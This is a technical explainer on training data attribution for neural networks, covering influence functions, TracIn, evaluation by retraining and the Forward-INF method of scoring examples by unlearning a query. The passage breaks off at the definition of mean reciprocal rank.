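# Attributing model behaviour to training examples by how their loss changes under perturbed fine-tuning

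## What does it mean for a training example to influence a model?

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. An attribution method takes a trained model and one output, and scores each training example by how much it mattered to that output. Developers use these scores to debug models, choose training data and look for contaminated or poisoned text. One family of methods trains the model slightly further to make the output either more likely or less likely, and uses the change in loss on each training example as its score. These scores are a proxy for influence, which has a precise definition but almost always takes too much computation to measure.

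### Loss, gradient and query

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network, 124 million of them in the small model GPT-2), the usual definition is

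$$\ell(x,\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over the text. Say a small model continues the words "The ferry to Skye leaves from" with "Mallaig", a word to which it gave a probability of 0.25. If "Mallaig" is a single token, the loss on the continuation is $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero. The continuation is the *query*: the output whose origin in the training data someone wants to find.

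The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla\ell(x,\theta)$, has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\ell(x,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. *Fine-tuning* repeats this on a model that has already finished its main training, usually with far less text. A few steps on the ferry sentence might raise the probability of "Mallaig" from 0.25 to 0.5. *Gradient ascent* changes the minus sign to a plus, which raises the loss on the sentence. Researchers call this unlearning when they use it to remove something a model has learned. The model uses the same parameters for all texts, so a step on one sentence also changes the loss on others, perhaps a lot for a page of West Highland boat times and hardly at all for a bread recipe.

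### Influence as a counterfactual

The *influence* of a training example $z$ on a query $q$ is the change in the query's loss after someone removes $z$ and trains the model again:

$$I(z,q) = \ell(q,\theta_{-z}) - \ell(q,\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters of the retrained model. If the loss on "Mallaig" rises from 1.39 to 1.45 without the page of boat times, that page has an influence of 0.06. A negative value means that the page made the query less likely. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this way of posing the question from statistics into deep learning.

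Influence differs from resemblance. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared its own gradient-based method with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, on an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact, but the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that moved the model's prediction. Some of those passages only reinforced common names or familiar kinds of relation.

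Measuring influence literally as defined requires a new training run for every example. The training set that Chang and colleagues used holds 365 million passages, and pretraining a large model is expensive even once. Training also starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, point out that the resulting variation often exceeds the effect of a single example. Averaging over many runs solves this problem on a small scale. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the influence of 50 text sequences in a training set of just 1,024 by removing them one at a time and retraining the smallest GPT-2. With 50 random seeds, this took 2,550 training runs.

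### The influence function

Koh and Liang's way around retraining is the *influence function*, which gives the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of all $n$ training examples cancel out. A little extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ upsets the balance by $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, and the parameters shift until the gradients of the training set make up the difference. How far they have to shift depends on how fast those gradients change as the parameters move. The *Hessian* $H$ records exactly that: it is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. Balance returns when $H\,\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, so the shift is $\Delta\theta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the query's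 gradient converts the shift in parameters into a change in the query's loss:

$$I(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to $z$. Later papers often drop the $1/n$, which doesn't change the ranking of examples.

The Hessian measures the curvature of the loss surface. The same push moves the parameters a hundred times further along a direction with curvature 1 than along one with curvature 100, because the other training examples hold the parameters in place more firmly where the curvature is high. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. An example with a modest gradient can therefore have a large influence if little else in the training set constrains the direction in which it pushes.

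The approximation is very good for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits, took the 500 training points with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified digit, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones. But the derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that the model is at its minimum, and a neural network meets neither condition. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to models of up to 52 billion parameters and warned that it matches the effect of retraining poorly in neural networks.

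Much of the error seems to come from the approximations used to compute the formula. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiated through an entire training run to get the exact effect of a small change in each example's weight. They removed random 1% portions of the instruction data for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and retrained it. Their predictions of the test loss had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real losses, while earlier methods did no better than chance. They held the random seed fixed, which removes run-to-run noise and raises the correlation somewhat, but the gap between their method and earlier ones is too wide for that to explain.

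### The Fisher matrix as a substitute

The most drastic shortcut is to replace the Hessian with an approximation. For the smallest GPT-2, the Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries, which makes it too large to invert. If the network is not at a minimum, the Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss surface curves downwards in some directions, and the derivation then fails. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give these negative eigenvalues as the reason for using the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has them, plus a small damping term that keeps it invertible.

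A close relative is the *Fisher information matrix*:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x)^{\top}\right].$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter and each pair of parameters, and computing it requires only first derivatives. If the texts in the average come from the model's own predictions, $F$ equals the expected Hessian of the loss, as *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) explains. In practice, people usually average over the real training text instead. This gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", which *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls "at best, a questionable choice" as a measure of curvature.

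It also takes little compute, so it remains in use. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) averages over training text and keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which leaves one number per parameter, the average squared gradient. A large entry means that predictions across the training set depend heavily on that parameter. The diagonal omits how parameters act together, which the full Hessian would include.

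### TracIn

Another approximation uses the training run itself instead of the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an idealised measure that credits each example $z$ with the drop in the query's loss from each step that uses $z$. The credits of all examples add up to the total drop in the query's loss over the whole of training.

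Nobody knows the queries before training begins, so the practical method, TracIn, reconstructs the credits afterwards. A small step on $z$ lowers the query's loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients (multiply matching entries, then add up the results). The dot product is large and positive when the gradients point the same way, that is, when a step that improves the prediction of $z$ also improves the prediction of $q$. TracIn computes it at $k$ saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, from different moments in training:

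$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i).$$

Examples with positive scores are *proponents* of the query, and those with negative scores are *opponents*. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the dot-product estimate of a training step's effect on the loss and the actual change. This check covered only single steps, so it doesn't show how well a few checkpoints represent a long run.

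TracIn and the influence function can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose forty pages in the training set mention that the Skye ferry leaves from Mallaig. Deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so the influence function gives each a score near zero, even though together they may be the whole reason the model answers "Mallaig". TracIn gives credit to all forty. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, which is reasonable if the goal is to find where an answer came from, but it is a drawback for predicting the effect of a deletion.

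### Checking a method against retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes retraining large models to verify attributions as computationally prohibitive. Researchers therefore test their methods on small models or settle for a substitute that needs less compute.

The most direct test is *leave-out retraining*, which removes the examples a method scores highest for a query, retrains the model and measures its loss on the query. Removing a group of examples has a bigger and steadier effect than removing one. A fair comparison also removes a different group of the same size because, as Li and colleagues note, a smaller training set means fewer training steps when the number of passes over the data stays the same.

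The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, tests the whole list of scores and not just its top. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define it as follows. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f$ on the query, for instance the negative of the loss. Predict that output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$, which compares rank orders, between real and predicted outputs:

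$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Using the sum assumes that the effects of separate examples add, which is false for near-copies.

Li and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 500 times, five times on each of 100 subsets containing half the data. The best method they tried scored 0.39. Accounting for curvature improved the results. A plain dot product of compressed gradients at the final checkpoint scored 0.06, while a method that combined gradients compressed to the same size with an approximate inverse Hessian scored 0.31.

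Chang and colleagues introduced the *tail-patch* test, which needs no retraining, for models too large to train twice. They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single high-scoring example with the original training settings, and measure how much the probability of the query rises. They then average this rise over the ten top-scored examples. Later work often takes one step on a single batch of all the top examples. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does so with 128 examples and reports the change in the logarithm of the probability. Berdoz and colleagues use the absolute change, so a fall in probability counts as much as a rise.

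Training on an example once more at the end is different from never having trained on it, so a good tail-patch result is indirect evidence about influence. In the one comparison that Li and colleagues made on GPT-2, methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, and the relationship was nearly linear. The exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts instead of their gradients. Li and colleagues suspect that it misses the examples that produce the largest parameter updates, which are the ones that score well when the test is a single training step.

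### The price of a gradient

Both the influence function and TracIn need the gradient of every training example. Computing the loss takes one run of the text through the model, called a *forward pass*, and gives a single number. Computing the gradient also requires working backwards through all the layers, with the intermediate results of the forward pass still in memory, and gives one number for each of the model's parameters. In tests on an image model, Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass and 5.36 times as much memory.

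Processing the gradients of a whole training set takes a long time, even with current methods. Li and colleagues needed about 68 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, to process 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million examples, they needed at least 180 hours on two H200s. They had cut the examples to at most 1,024 tokens for the smaller model and 512 for the larger, and both sets were far smaller than a pretraining corpus. A standard way of storing the compressed gradients took 1.6 terabytes for the smaller model. Li and colleagues reduced that to 81 gigabytes with a slightly lower tail-patch score, but they still had to process all the data.

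Stored training gradients can be reused for every later query, but computing them takes as much computation for one query as for thousands. Ko and colleagues avoid this step by relying on their mirrored influence hypothesis, that a training example's effect on the query correlates with the query's effect on the example. If this holds, their method can compute gradients only for the query and run just two forward passes for each training example.

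## Why might training on the query reveal which examples influenced it?

If the mirrored influence hypothesis is right, a single retraining can replace one retraining per example: add the query to the training set, train again, and see how the loss on each training example has changed. Ko and colleagues define influence in both directions by retraining. Write $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that result from training on a dataset $D$. The *train-to-test* influence of an example $z$ on a query $q$ is

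$$\mathrm{Inf}(z\to q)=\ell(q,\theta(D))-\ell(q,\theta(D\setminus\{z\})),$$

and the *test-to-train* influence is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z\leftarrow q)=\ell(z,\theta(D\cup\{q\}))-\ell(z,\theta(D)).$$

Each influence is the loss with an extra text in the training set minus the loss without it, so a negative value means that the extra text helped. Train-to-test influence is therefore $I(z,q)$ with the sign reversed, or −0.06 for the page of boat times. To find the page's test-to-train influence, we would add the ferry sentence to the training data, retrain, and measure the change in the page's loss, which might be −0.02. The two numbers can differ, because the hypothesis requires only that they rise and fall together across the training set. A ranking by one can then substitute for a ranking by the other.

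### Why the approximations are symmetric

The theoretical case comes from the influence function. Write $g_q$ and $g_z$ for the gradients of the loss on the query and on the example. With its sign reversed, the influence function then reads

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z\to q)\approx-\tfrac{1}{n}\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z.$$

Adding the query with the weight of one training example shifts the parameters by $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_q$, and the loss on $z$ changes by

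$$\mathrm{Inf}(z\leftarrow q)\approx-\tfrac{1}{n}\,g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_q.$$

These two expressions are equal. A single number equals its own transpose, so $g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z=g_z^{\top}(H^{-1})^{\top}g_q$. The Hessian is symmetric because the order in which we differentiate by two parameters doesn't change the result. The inverse of a symmetric matrix is also symmetric, so $(H^{-1})^{\top}=H^{-1}$.

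TracIn's score sums $\eta_i\,g_z\cdot g_q$ over the checkpoints. Because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of its two vectors, training on the query at each checkpoint with the same learning rate and recording the effect on $z$ would give the same sum.

Symmetry alone saves no computation, since $g_z$ appears in both formulas. The saving comes from measuring the effect instead of calculating it. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) shows the connection for a single small ascent step on the query, $\theta'=\theta+\gamma F^{-1}g_q$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix and $\gamma$ is the step size. To first order, the loss on a training example then changes by

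$$\ell(z,\theta')-\ell(z,\theta)\approx\gamma\,g_z^{\top}F^{-1}g_q,$$

which is the influence function with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, up to a constant. Two forward passes on $z$ give a value for this product, and nobody has to compute $g_z$. Because the step goes uphill, examples that helped the query now get positive scores. Ko and colleagues' own method, Forward-INF, leaves out the Fisher matrix, so a small step measures the plain dot product $g_z\cdot g_q$.

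### A two-parameter example

If a model has two parameters and a query has gradient $(1,0)$, an ascent step of 0.1 times this gradient moves the parameters by $(0.1,0)$. Example A has gradient $(0.5,0)$, so its loss rises by $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. Example B has gradient $(1,5)$, so its loss rises by $1\times0.1+5\times0=0.10$.

We can also train on the examples and measure the query's loss. A descent step on A with the same learning rate moves the parameters by $(-0.05,0)$, which lowers the query's loss by 0.05. A descent step on B moves them by $(-0.1,-0.5)$ and lowers the query's loss by 0.10. These drops exactly match those in the losses on A and B when we train on the query. B ranks above A both ways, even though A's gradient points the same way as the query's and B's points mostly in a different direction, because B's gradient is about ten times as long.

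Curvature can reverse this ranking. Suppose the Hessian of the training loss ties the two parameters together:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $g_q^{\top}H^{-1}$ is $(\tfrac{2}{3},-\tfrac{1}{3})$. Its product with A's gradient is $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and its product with B's is $\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{5}{3}=-1$, so B changes from the strongest proponent to an opponent. Training on B pushes the second parameter down a long way, and fitting the rest of the training set then pulls the first parameter up, which hurts the query. Each formula is symmetric, so swapping the roles of query and example doesn't change its scores, but a plain ascent step can still disagree with the influence function.

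### Tests by retraining

Ko and colleagues also checked the hypothesis by retraining models in two settings. The first was logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, trained by a deterministic algorithm. Such a model has a single best solution, and training reaches it almost exactly every time, so the effect of one image is measurable. For each of the ten test images with the highest loss, they computed both influences across the training images. The average Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relation is to a straight line, were 0.9975 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.9939 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 0.9673 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

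The rank correlations were lower, at 0.9027, 0.7274 and 0.8069. Ko and colleagues attribute this to a dense cluster of examples with nearly identical values, whose order is nearly arbitrary. If so, the two influences agree well on the few examples that matter most and less well on the rest, which is acceptable for a method meant to find the most influential examples. But logistic regression is where the influence function is most accurate, so the test mainly confirms the derivation.

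The second setting was a small convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which processes the data in random batches. The randomness of training hid the effect of single images, so Ko and colleagues measured the influence between groups of training images and a set of test images. To make the effects large, they gave half of the training images wrong labels and sorted the images into 30 groups, with the share of wrong labels rising evenly from 0% in the first group to 100% in the last. All the test images had correct labels.

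| Setting | Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single images | Pearson | 0.9975 | 0.9939 | 0.9673 |
| | Spearman | 0.9027 | 0.7274 | 0.8069 |
| Convolutional network, 30 groups | Pearson | 0.9640 | 0.9752 | 0.8551 |
| | Spearman | 0.9907 | 0.9915 | 0.8848 |

These correlations are high, but the design could produce them without any mirrored influence between particular images. Removing a group with only wrong labels makes the network better on the clean test images, and removing a clean group makes it worse. In the other direction, adding clean test images to the training set pushes the network towards correct labels, which lowers the loss on clean groups and raises it on mislabelled ones. Both influences therefore rise with a group's share of wrong labels, so they would correlate across the 30 groups even if neither predicted the other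 among groups of equal label quality.

Results with fewer wrong labels don't show clearly whether label quality is driving the correlation. When only 20% of all the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.7521, which fits that explanation, but at 30% it was 0.9697, higher than at 50%. Ko and colleagues attribute the low figure to noise, which is also plausible. A sharper test would give every group the same share of wrong labels, or use random groups like those used for the linear datamodeling score. The effects would then be smaller, and averaging out the noise would take many more runs. For this reason, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, retrained up to 100 times on each of 100 random subsets.

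The theory offers little support for the group result because it covers small changes, such as adding or removing one example. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that removing a whole group is too large a change for the theory, and they leave a general proof to future work. Neither of the two settings involved a language model.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Both derivations hold for very small steps. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* notes that in practice people take larger steps, and sometimes several of them. The curvature of each text's loss then starts to matter. Suppose the query's loss and example A's loss both have a curvature of 4 along the first parameter. The ascent step on the query moves that parameter by 0.1, and A's loss rises by $0.05+\tfrac{1}{2}\times4\times0.1^2=0.07$. An ascent step on A at the same learning rate moves the parameter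 by 0.05, because A's gradient is half as long as the query's, and the query's loss rises by 0.055. With a learning rate ten times as high, the two losses rise by 2.5 and 1.0.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how quickly such first-order estimates become less accurate. They left one example out of one training step, completed the run, and compared the actual effect on a test loss with the estimate. For a small digit classifier, the rank correlation was 0.786 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.205 at 0.001. The error also grew with the number of training steps after the omission. Their estimates use gradients, but interpreting a loss-change score as an influence function relies on the same linear approximation.

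Models that have not converged present a different difficulty. The formula $g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$ stays symmetric at any point in training, since any symmetric matrix between the two gradients has this property. But the formula may no longer match the effect of retraining in either direction. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split this mismatch into five parts and found that three account for most of it in neural networks:

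- The influence function describes what would happen if training continued from the current parameters, whereas real retraining starts from random ones and may end at a different solution.
- The damping term holds the parameters close to where they are.
- A model that stopped early would have changed with further training anyway, whether or not anyone removed an example.

Fine-tuning on the query also starts from the finished model's parameters. It may therefore give a good estimate of how that model responds to a small change, but a poor estimate of what the model would have been if trained without the example.

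Modern language models add a complication because developers usually train them with Adam or its variant AdamW, not plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. A fixed divisor would act like a symmetric matrix between the two gradients and cause no problem, but Adam's divisor includes the gradient of whatever text the model is training on. On the first step, Adam has no history, so it divides each gradient entry by its own size and leaves only the sign. In the two-parameter example, with a step of 0.1 per parameter, ascent on the query still raises the losses of A and B by 0.05 and 0.10. But training on either A or B now lowers the query's loss by 0.10, so the mirrored scores for B are twice those for A even though their effects on the query are equal.

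Late in a long run, the accumulated history outweighs any one example, so the divisor is nearly constant. A fine-tune with a fresh optimiser has none of that history. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an example's credit under Adam depends on the query's gradient and Adam's update direction, so multiplying two gradients no longer gives the right value. They also estimated each example's average contribution by retraining a model on many subsets of its data, once with SGD and once with Adam. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.058, though some of the disagreement may be noise, since such estimates vary between runs. Deng and colleagues found a smaller but still large effect on GPT-2 trained with AdamW. Estimates that accounted for AdamW had a rank correlation of 0.734 with the real effects, compared with 0.372 for estimates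 that assumed SGD.

The order of training breaks the symmetry even with plain gradient descent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider the effect of leaving $z$ out of step $t$ in a run of $T$ steps, which is approximately

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t).$$

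Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. The bracket describes how later training changes the parameter shift caused by training on $z$. The query's gradient is taken at the end of training, and the example's is taken at step $t$, when the model trained on it. Swapping the two texts would require the query's gradient at step $t$ and the example's at the end, which are different vectors from the ones used here.

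Later texts can therefore reduce the influence of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document on quantum computing, whose influence shrinks if many similar documents follow. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they estimated that influence was high very briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. A loss-change score can't reflect this history because it depends only on the text and on the models before and after fine-tuning. If the page of boat times appeared once near the start of training and once near the end, both copies would get the same score. TracIn recovers some of the history from its checkpoints, but fine-tuning the finished model gives only the last term of TracIn's sum.

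### Coupling is not causation

Even when the symmetry holds perfectly, a score that stays the same when two texts are swapped can't show which one affected the other. It measures how much changing the model's prediction of one text changes its prediction of the other. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard et al., 2021) likewise uses the dot product of two gradients to measure the similarity between any two inputs, whether from the training set or the test set. It takes gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, but the same reasoning applies.

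Charpiat and colleagues also describe an asymmetric version, which fixes the size of the change at one input instead of the learning rate. In the two-parameter example, raising the query's loss by 0.1 raises A's by 0.05 and B's by 0.10, as before. Raising A's loss by 0.1 raises the query's by 0.2, but raising B's by 0.1 raises the query's by only about 0.004, because most of a change to B is unrelated to the query. The symmetric version doesn't show this difference between A and B, but it is closer to what happens in training, where all examples in a batch share a learning rate.

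The calculation is the same whether or not the model trained on $z$, so Grosse and colleagues could use sentences from outside the training set to study what influence functions respond to. Their query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", in which both the person and the country are invented. Rewordings that kept the meaning and put the name last had consistently high influence. Irrelevant sentences, and sentences without the name, had almost none. For a text outside the training set, the formula estimates the effect of adding it, but the text cannot have contributed to the model's existing output.

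Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model trained on a given text, provides a parallel from real data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) examined news stories that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. It tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on versions it had not trained on, though it had trained on other versions of the same stories. Of the scores for these unseen versions, 61% crossed a threshold meant to admit 1% of unseen texts. For stories without other versions, the rate was 1.2%. These scores don't involve fine-tuning on a query, but loss-change scores could have the same problem. Fine-tuning on the query may strongly change the loss on an unseen page of ferry times because the model learned the same facts from other pages. Testing with texts from outside the training set can check for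 this.

Even when a page is known to have been in the training set, a rise in its loss doesn't show that it influenced the model's answer. Fine-tuning the model away from "Mallaig" may raise the loss on all forty pages that name the port, even though no single page was necessary for the answer. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) use the mirrored approach for image generators in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, and they state explicitly that it doesn't establish a causal relation from the training item to the output. They rely instead on the correlation found in earlier experiments.

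The same symmetry weakens the tail-patch test. If its training step is small and plain, the effect on the query's loss is the learning rate times $g_q\cdot g_z$, the same product that a plain ascent step on the query measures. A loss-change method can therefore do well on the test just because both measure this product. Berdoz and colleagues say that their version of the test captures the "overall coupling" between training and test samples. Retraining without the examples avoids this circularity because it changes the data the model learns from.

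## How is influence scored by unlearning the query?

Even one retraining per query is expensive, so Ko and colleagues use fine-tuning instead. Their method, Forward-INF, starts from the finished model and pushes a copy of it away from the query:

1. Copy the trained parameters, $\theta_0=\theta$.
2. Take $K$ ascent steps on the query with learning rate $\alpha$: $\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j+\alpha\nabla\ell(q,\theta_j)$.
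3. Run each training example $z$ through the original model and through the changed copy, to get $\ell(z,\theta_0)$ and $\ell(z,\theta_K)$.
4. Subtract to get the score, $s(z)=\ell(z,\theta_K)-\ell(z,\theta_0)$.

In the ferry example, a few unlearning steps might lower the probability of "Mallaig" from 0.25 to 0.05. If the loss rises from 2.10 to 2.16 on the page of boat times and from 1.800 to 1.801 on the bread recipe, their scores are 0.06 and 0.001, so the page of boat times ranks higher.

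The original model's losses are the same for every query, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Each new query still requires one forward pass on every training example, whereas gradient methods can reuse their stored gradients. Forward-INF is therefore better suited to a few queries than to thousands.

### What the shortcut leaves out

Ko and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to justify fine-tuning the model instead of retraining it. Retraining with a small weight $\epsilon$ on the query minimises the average training loss plus $\epsilon\,\ell(q,\theta)$. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained model, so they drop that loss from the expansion. Only the query's term remains, and a step against the query's gradient lowers it.

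The dropped part is as large as the part they keep. For a parameter shift $\Delta$, the expansion to second order is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta+\epsilon\,g_q^{\top}\Delta.$$

The shift caused by retraining is proportional to $\epsilon$, so both terms are proportional to $\epsilon^2$. Keeping both gives $\Delta=-\epsilon H^{-1}g_q$, which leads to the influence function. Without the first term, the expression is linear and has no minimum, so users of Forward-INF have to choose $K$ and $\alpha$.

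They also checked the shortcut against real retraining, using the 30 groups of images with different shares of wrong labels. With two ascent steps on 500 clean test images, the Pearson correlation between Forward-INF's scores and the retrained test-to-train influence was 0.9951 on MNIST and 0.9862 on CIFAR-10. With 50 test images, the CIFAR-10 correlation fell to 0.9050. Differences in label quality could again explain much of this agreement. The check also covered groups of images, while most uses of Forward-INF involve single images.

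### Ascent and the choice of settings

Descent would follow the hypothesis more closely, since the hypothesis is about training on the query. Ko and colleagues default to ascent because a trained model often already predicts the query well, which makes the gradient small. The first step is the same size in both directions, but later steps differ. If the model gives a one-token answer a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for that token has size $1-p$, which is 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Descent shrinks it further, while ascent makes it fifty times as large by the time $p$ falls to 0.5, so the losses on training examples change enough to compare.

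This advantage depends on taking sizeable steps. As the steps shrink towards zero, ascent and descent give the same scores with opposite signs. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the two worked about equally well.

$K$ and $\alpha$ are tuned using some of the training examples as queries. The most influential training example for such a query should be the query itself, so the settings are adjusted until it ranks first. For a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100, as few as 25 such queries were enough to choose settings that found every duplicate. Settings tuned this way are good at finding copies but may not be the best for ranking examples that are merely related to the query.

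### Leaked duplicates

Test images sometimes leak into a training set by accident. Ko and colleagues simulated this on the same task by using training images as queries, then counted how often each method ranked the query's own copy first. The table gives the best result for each method, with the time per query on one consumer graphics card.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Minutes | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Minutes |
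|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 45% | 15 | 0% | 38–570 |
| TracIn | 6% | 36–60 | 10% | 215 |
| Forward-INF | 100% | 0.3 | 95% | 1.5 |

On the larger images of ImageNet-100, Forward-INF found 88% of the copies. The percentages are rough because Ko and colleagues selected only 20 test images, which they say they did because the other methods were slow.

Duplicate detection is an easy test for a method that unlearns the query, because the training set contains a copy of the query. The copy's score is $\ell(q,\theta_K)-\ell(q,\theta_0)$, which the ascent steps are designed to increase. Another example can outrank the copy only if its loss rises by more than the query's loss. A search for identical images would also find the copy, without using a model.

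Ko and colleagues explain that TracIn fails because, although the duplicate's gradient points the same way as the query's, other examples with longer gradients can have larger dot products with the query's gradient. The same problem affects Forward-INF when its steps are very small. In the two-parameter example, an ascent step of $(0.1,0)$ raises the loss on a copy of the query by 0.10 and the loss on an example with gradient $(3,5)$ by 0.30. Forward-INF probably avoids this by taking several sizeable steps, each following the query's gradient as it changes and grows. If so, it succeeds here because it departs from the small-step theory behind it.

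The influence function also performed poorly. It requires an iterative approximation to the inverse Hessian, and Ko and colleagues suspect that the approximation did not converge. On CIFAR-10, the influence function found 45% of the copies with 1,000 iterations and none with 10,000.

### Other uses of Forward-INF

A harder test uses pairs of CIFAR-100 training and test images that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang identified by retraining many models. In these pairs, the model classifies the test image correctly largely because it has memorised the training image. Forward-INF retrieved the same training images in the examples Ko and colleagues show, but they give no overall success rate. They also note that the strongest pairs are near-duplicates.

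They tested Forward-INF on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For each of 20 objects, they fine-tuned the model on images of the object, generated new ones, and used Forward-INF to search for the fine-tuning images among other training images, some with similar captions. It ranked a fine-tuning image first for every object, even with 20,000 candidates. The model had learned those images last, which may have made them unusually easy to find. When Serrà and colleagues retrained image generators without the top-ranked images, Forward-INF did only modestly better than random selection.

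To test whether the scores find mislabelled data, Ko and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and scored each image's influence on itself. They found more than 80% of the wrong labels by checking the 300 highest-scoring images, compared with about 1,500 when they used the influence function. With ten classes, about 40 of the 400 random labels would have been correct by chance, leaving about 360 wrong ones. Since 80% of 360 is 288, nearly all of the top 300 must have been mislabelled. This is useful for cleaning data, but mislabelled images are also difficult ones, so the result doesn't show whether the scores measure influence or difficulty.

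### Tracing facts in a language model

Ko and colleagues' one language experiment uses the benchmark from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022). Its training examples are sentences from encyclopaedia abstracts with a name blanked out, which the model learns to fill in. Each query asks for one fact, and its correct answers, or proponents, are the training sentences that state that fact. Each query has 83 proponents on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately. To save time, a method scores only a candidate set that contains the proponents and some distractors.

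The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If $r_q$ is the position of the first proponent in the ranking for query $q$, then

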